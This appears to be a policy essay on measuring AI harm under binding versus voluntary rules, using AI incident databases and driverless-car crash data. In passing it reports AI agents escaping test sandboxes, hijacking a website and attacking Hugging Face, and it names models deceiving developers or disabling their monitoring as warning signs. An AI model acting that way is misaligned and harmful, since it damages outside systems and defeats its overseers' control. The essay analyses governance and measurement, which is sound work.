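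Broad laws can also prevent harm by making companies expect to be sued. This effect was probably small before July, because no state had sued an AI developer over an escape from a test environment, and OpenAI had little reason to think that nuisance law applied to its sandboxes. California's suit gives developers more reason to worry, so it could make later tests safer even if it does nothing about the attack on Hugging Face. But as in Calfee and Craswell's model, companies may favour precautions that a judge can easily see. OpenAI announced its four outside evaluators on the day California sued. The evaluators may prove valuable, but an unpublicized, well-isolated test environment could protect the public just as much.

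Better reporting might also have helped prevent incidents. If a law had required OpenAI to report the hijacking of the German website within 15 days of discovering it, and OpenAI had noticed it at the time, officials would have known by June that its agents could get out of their test environments. Officials could have used the several weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face to warn other companies and ask OpenAI what it was doing about the problem. But SB 53 gives California no power to stop a dangerous test, so OpenAI could have carried on testing anyway.

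## What counts of AI incidents can show

If binding law protects better than company promises, companies under binding law should have fewer incidents for the same amount of AI use. No published study appears to test this. Economists were able to compare accidents at chemical plants inside and outside a voluntary programme because every plant had to report its accidents, but AI companies still largely decide which incidents the public hears about.

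In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched published reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for signs that companies had followed three frameworks: the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law, and a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST. In 77 percent of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires, while 49 percent showed high alignment with the NIST framework.

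This doesn't mean that the voluntary framework works better, because Mumtaz and colleagues checked the same incidents against each framework instead of comparing companies under different ones. The NIST scores were high mainly because companies often withdrew a system after it did harm, and the AI Act's monitoring duties didn't yet apply when the study came out.

Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5 percent at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3 percent of the rest. But Mumtaz and colleagues counted how an incident was discovered as one of their signs of monitoring, so much of this difference results from their method.

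*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) also discusses regulation and incident counts, but it treats one company's own intervention as regulation, so it can't separate the effect of law from that of voluntary action.

### Two incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces the database's aims to aviation, where incident reports have helped make flying safer. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it before publishing. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), reporting is voluntary and nobody has a particular incentive to do it. Most of the material comes from the news.

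The database held 657 incidents in May 2024, and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. This growth may not reflect a trend in harm, though Booth (2026), writing in TIME, cited the rising counts as a sign that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer.

The database's editors warn against reading its counts as a measure of how often AI incidents happen. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database's editor describes noticing reports of faked election videos in Kosovo and then searching back through the local press for more. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. That share probably reflects the careful search there, not a tenth of the world's AI incidents happening in Kosovo.

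Each entry also counts once, however serious it is. One entry is about scammers who used AI-generated pictures of a missing dog to ask a Florida family for money, and another is about a mass shooting that ChatGPT allegedly helped someone plan.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news articles automatically and uses AI to label them. It includes both incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Recent entries include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The OECD's total is nearly 12 times the other database's, which shows how much a count depends on what people decide to include.

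Neither database measures exposure, such as the hours people use AI or the number of tasks agents carry out. Researchers need this to turn a count into a rate. If incidents double while use quadruples, the risk per hour has halved. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this would also happen if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

Exposure also affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI has an enormous number of users and gets a lot of press coverage, so the ranking is weak evidence that its products are unusually dangerous.

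*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, compares an index of incidents with usage and finds that incidents have grown more slowly than use. But it warns that the AI Incident Database probably misses a growing share of incidents as they become too routine to make the news. This undercounting alone could make AI look safer.

### How a successful law can raise the count

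Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and companies report 20 percent of them, so the official count is 20. A new law then halves the number of incidents to 50 and raises the reporting rate to 80 percent. The official count doubles to 40, and anyone who looked only at that count would wrongly conclude that the law had made incidents more common.

The count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that companies report. If companies report 20 percent of 100 incidents, the count is 20. If a law then halves the number of incidents but raises the reporting rate above 40 percent, the count still rises. Under a voluntary system, incidents could instead rise to 150 while companies become more secretive and report only 10 percent, and the count would fall to 15.

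An incident can also be lost before anyone has to decide whether to report it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel with six stages. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record, and get that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If 80 percent of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, about 26 percent would end up in the database.

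A reporting law mainly helps by making companies disclose incidents they know about. It does much less for an incident that the company hasn't noticed, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Incident counts also over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who complain loudly. A hiring tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants may never appear in the counts, so a law that reduced this kind of harm would appear to have had no effect.

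### What researchers can calculate for driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the best-measured use of AI. Crashes are fairly easy to recognise, miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure, and American companies have had to report crashes since 2021. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, introduced this requirement in an order that it amended later that year and again in 2023 and 2025. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the order applies to crashes in which automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. It covers fully automated driving and, with looser requirements, systems that assist a human driver.

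Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash of a car that was driving itself, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain. They now have to report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the car crashed alone, or the car hit something instead of being hit. The deadline for reporting crashes that kill someone or put someone in hospital went from one day to five. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised another change, under which companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only sign that it was serious was that the car needed towing.

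Changes like these can lower the count without making any car safer. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged 577 of them too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. A threshold that excluded those crashes would have cut the count by 78 percent.

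The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, but Waymo publishes its own. Teoh and colleagues could therefore divide 64 crashes by about 50 million driverless miles to get a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty.

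This calculation depended on crash reports required by a binding rule and mileage that Waymo disclosed voluntarily. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 similar crashes, but without its mileage Teoh and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was a lot. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that no other company provides the driverless mileage data that Waymo does. A company with a good record has more reason to publish, so the others may not be as safe.

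In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding faulty cars, but without mileage, outsiders can't calculate most companies' crash rates. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be a good opportunity to add mileage.

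Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that cars have. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human-driven ones. But a company's cars could have a very safe mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

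Jang also found problems that would probably affect reports about AI agents. For driverless cars, Waymo entered "none" in the operator field, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one other. The companies' written descriptions could also mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but when Jang had an AI model read the descriptions, it identified only seven of these.

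### Do stricter state permits make driverless cars safer?

California has separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and offering a service, according to Manhattan Institute's *Why We Need Self-Driving Technology*. Arizona mostly lets companies certify for themselves that their cars meet certain conditions. Texas bars cities from regulating driverless cars and had no state permit for them until 28 May 2026, according to Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026). Figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough comparison for 2021 to 2024.

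| City | State permits | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Lighter | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | Stricter | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | Stricter | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | Lighter | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo's driverless cars compare less well with human drivers in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but San Francisco's stricter permits are unlikely to be the reason. Los Angeles has the same permits and a result close to Phoenix's. San Francisco's streets are different, and its human drivers had only about half as many reported crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Arizona's police also record crashes that cause $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000, which raises the human rate in Phoenix and makes Waymo look better there.

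The Austin figure is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent below the human rate instead of 3 percent above it.

Even with more data, comparing the states could mislead, because one state's law can affect safety in another. Waymo runs much the same technology everywhere, so if California's permits led it to make its cars safer, passengers in Phoenix would benefit too. The comparison would then show no difference between the states even though California's law had worked. The same problem arises when AI developers offer one model worldwide.

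Texas' new permit offers a somewhat better test because researchers can compare crashes in Texas before and after May 2026 with crashes in Arizona over the same period. They would need data from many miles of driving, since 5 million miles produce about six crashes at Waymo's overall rate, and a permit that prevented a fifth of them would remove only about one. They would also need mileage from the other companies, some of which may have more room to improve than Waymo.

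### California's first yearly summary

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed under SB 53. The report will describe the incidents in aggregate, without naming the companies. The office must also withhold anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

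The report should at least show whether the office is receiving any incident reports, and perhaps which of the act's four kinds of incident they concern. This would be useful because legislators would find it hard to ignore a steady flow of reports about models deceiving their developers.

A low number would be much harder to interpret. The office has said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the act's threshold, so a year of serious trouble with AI agents could still end with a report of zero incidents. Zero could also mean that companies failed to notice incidents or interpreted the definition narrowly, or that the incidents involved models below the compute threshold. The public won't be able to tell whether a low number reflects one of these causes or real safety.

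The first report will have no earlier year for comparison, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Later reports will allow comparisons, but the act doesn't require companies to say how many hours their agents ran. If reported incidents rose from two to six while agents ran for ten times as many hours, the hourly rate would have fallen by 70 percent. The office could make its figures far more useful by publishing the total hours of agent activity across all developers, which wouldn't identify any one company.

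Europe's reports may explain more about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies for the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause. Investigators can learn a lot from a few such reports, but they can't calculate a rate from them.

### A study that could compare voluntary and binding rules

Frontier developers are poor subjects for a decisive study because there are only a handful, and most of them fall under both California and EU law. Researchers would do better to study businesses that use AI agents, such as banks, hospitals and software firms. There are thousands of these, and different states could regulate them at different times. The results would apply less directly to developers, but they could show whether penalties change how carefully companies supervise AI.

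Everyone in the study would need the same definition of an incident. One possible definition is any case in which an agent enters a computer system without permission. This doesn't depend on local law or whether anyone was hurt, so a new law wouldn't change what researchers count. Companies would also have to record how many hours their agents worked.

The laws should start on different dates. If every state's law began in January 2028 and incidents then fell, the cause might be a safer model released that month. If the rate fell in one state in 2028, another in 2029 and a third in 2030, each time just after the law began, coincidence would be a much weaker explanation. States that act early may differ from the others in ways that also affect safety, so it would be even better for a regulator to bring companies into the scheme in random order.

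Finally, someone other than the companies has to look for incidents. Inspectors could read a random sample of agents' logs, or set up decoy websites that record any agent that breaks in. Suppose they find 25 incidents, five of which companies had already reported. The reporting rate is then about 20 percent, so if companies reported 20 incidents in total, roughly 100 occurred. This estimate is reliable only if inspectors and companies find incidents independently. If both mostly notice the obvious ones, researchers will overestimate the reporting rate and miss many hidden incidents.

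The table uses invented figures to show how these parts fit together. One state passes a law between the two years, and the other relies on voluntary promises throughout.

| | Reports | Reporting rate | Estimated incidents | Agent-hours | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law state, before | 20 | 20% | 100 | 10 million | 10 |
| Law state, after | 40 | 80% | 50 | 20 million | 2.5 |
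| Voluntary state, before | 20 | 20% | 100 | 10 million | 10 |
| Voluntary state, after | 32 | 20% | 160 | 20 million | 8 |

The incident rate fell to 2.5 in the state with the law and to 8 in the state without it. If both states would have followed the same path without the law, it reduced the rate by about 69 percent. The raw counts make the law look harmful because reports rose faster in the state that had it.

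To isolate the effect of penalties, companies in the state with voluntary commitments would have to promise exactly what the law requires in the other state. Otherwise, a precise law might work better than a vague promise because of its precision rather than its penalties. Researchers could test the effect of precision separately by giving some companies in each state a specific version of the duty and others a broad one.

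### Why catastrophes would escape even this study

Suppose binding law halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, from 1 percent in a country that relies on promises to 0.5 percent in an otherwise identical country with the law. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent in the first country and 95 percent in the second, so probably neither will have one in that time. Researchers would need about 4,700 years of data from each kind of country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

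Driverless cars have a milder version of this problem. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record. Ruling out the human rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so one busy fleet can drive enough miles for this test within a few years.

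Nobody can collect data on AI catastrophes in the same way. A single catastrophe could also harm people in both countries and lead governments everywhere to change their laws, which would end the comparison.

Researchers would have to count less serious events, which may not rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken declining rates of ordinary injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, but preventing falls and cuts had done little to prevent explosions. For AI, cases of agents disabling their monitoring are probably a better warning than wrong answers from chatbots, but choosing which events to count requires a theory of how a catastrophe would begin. If it began in a way nobody had foreseen, the early signs might not meet a study's definition of an incident.
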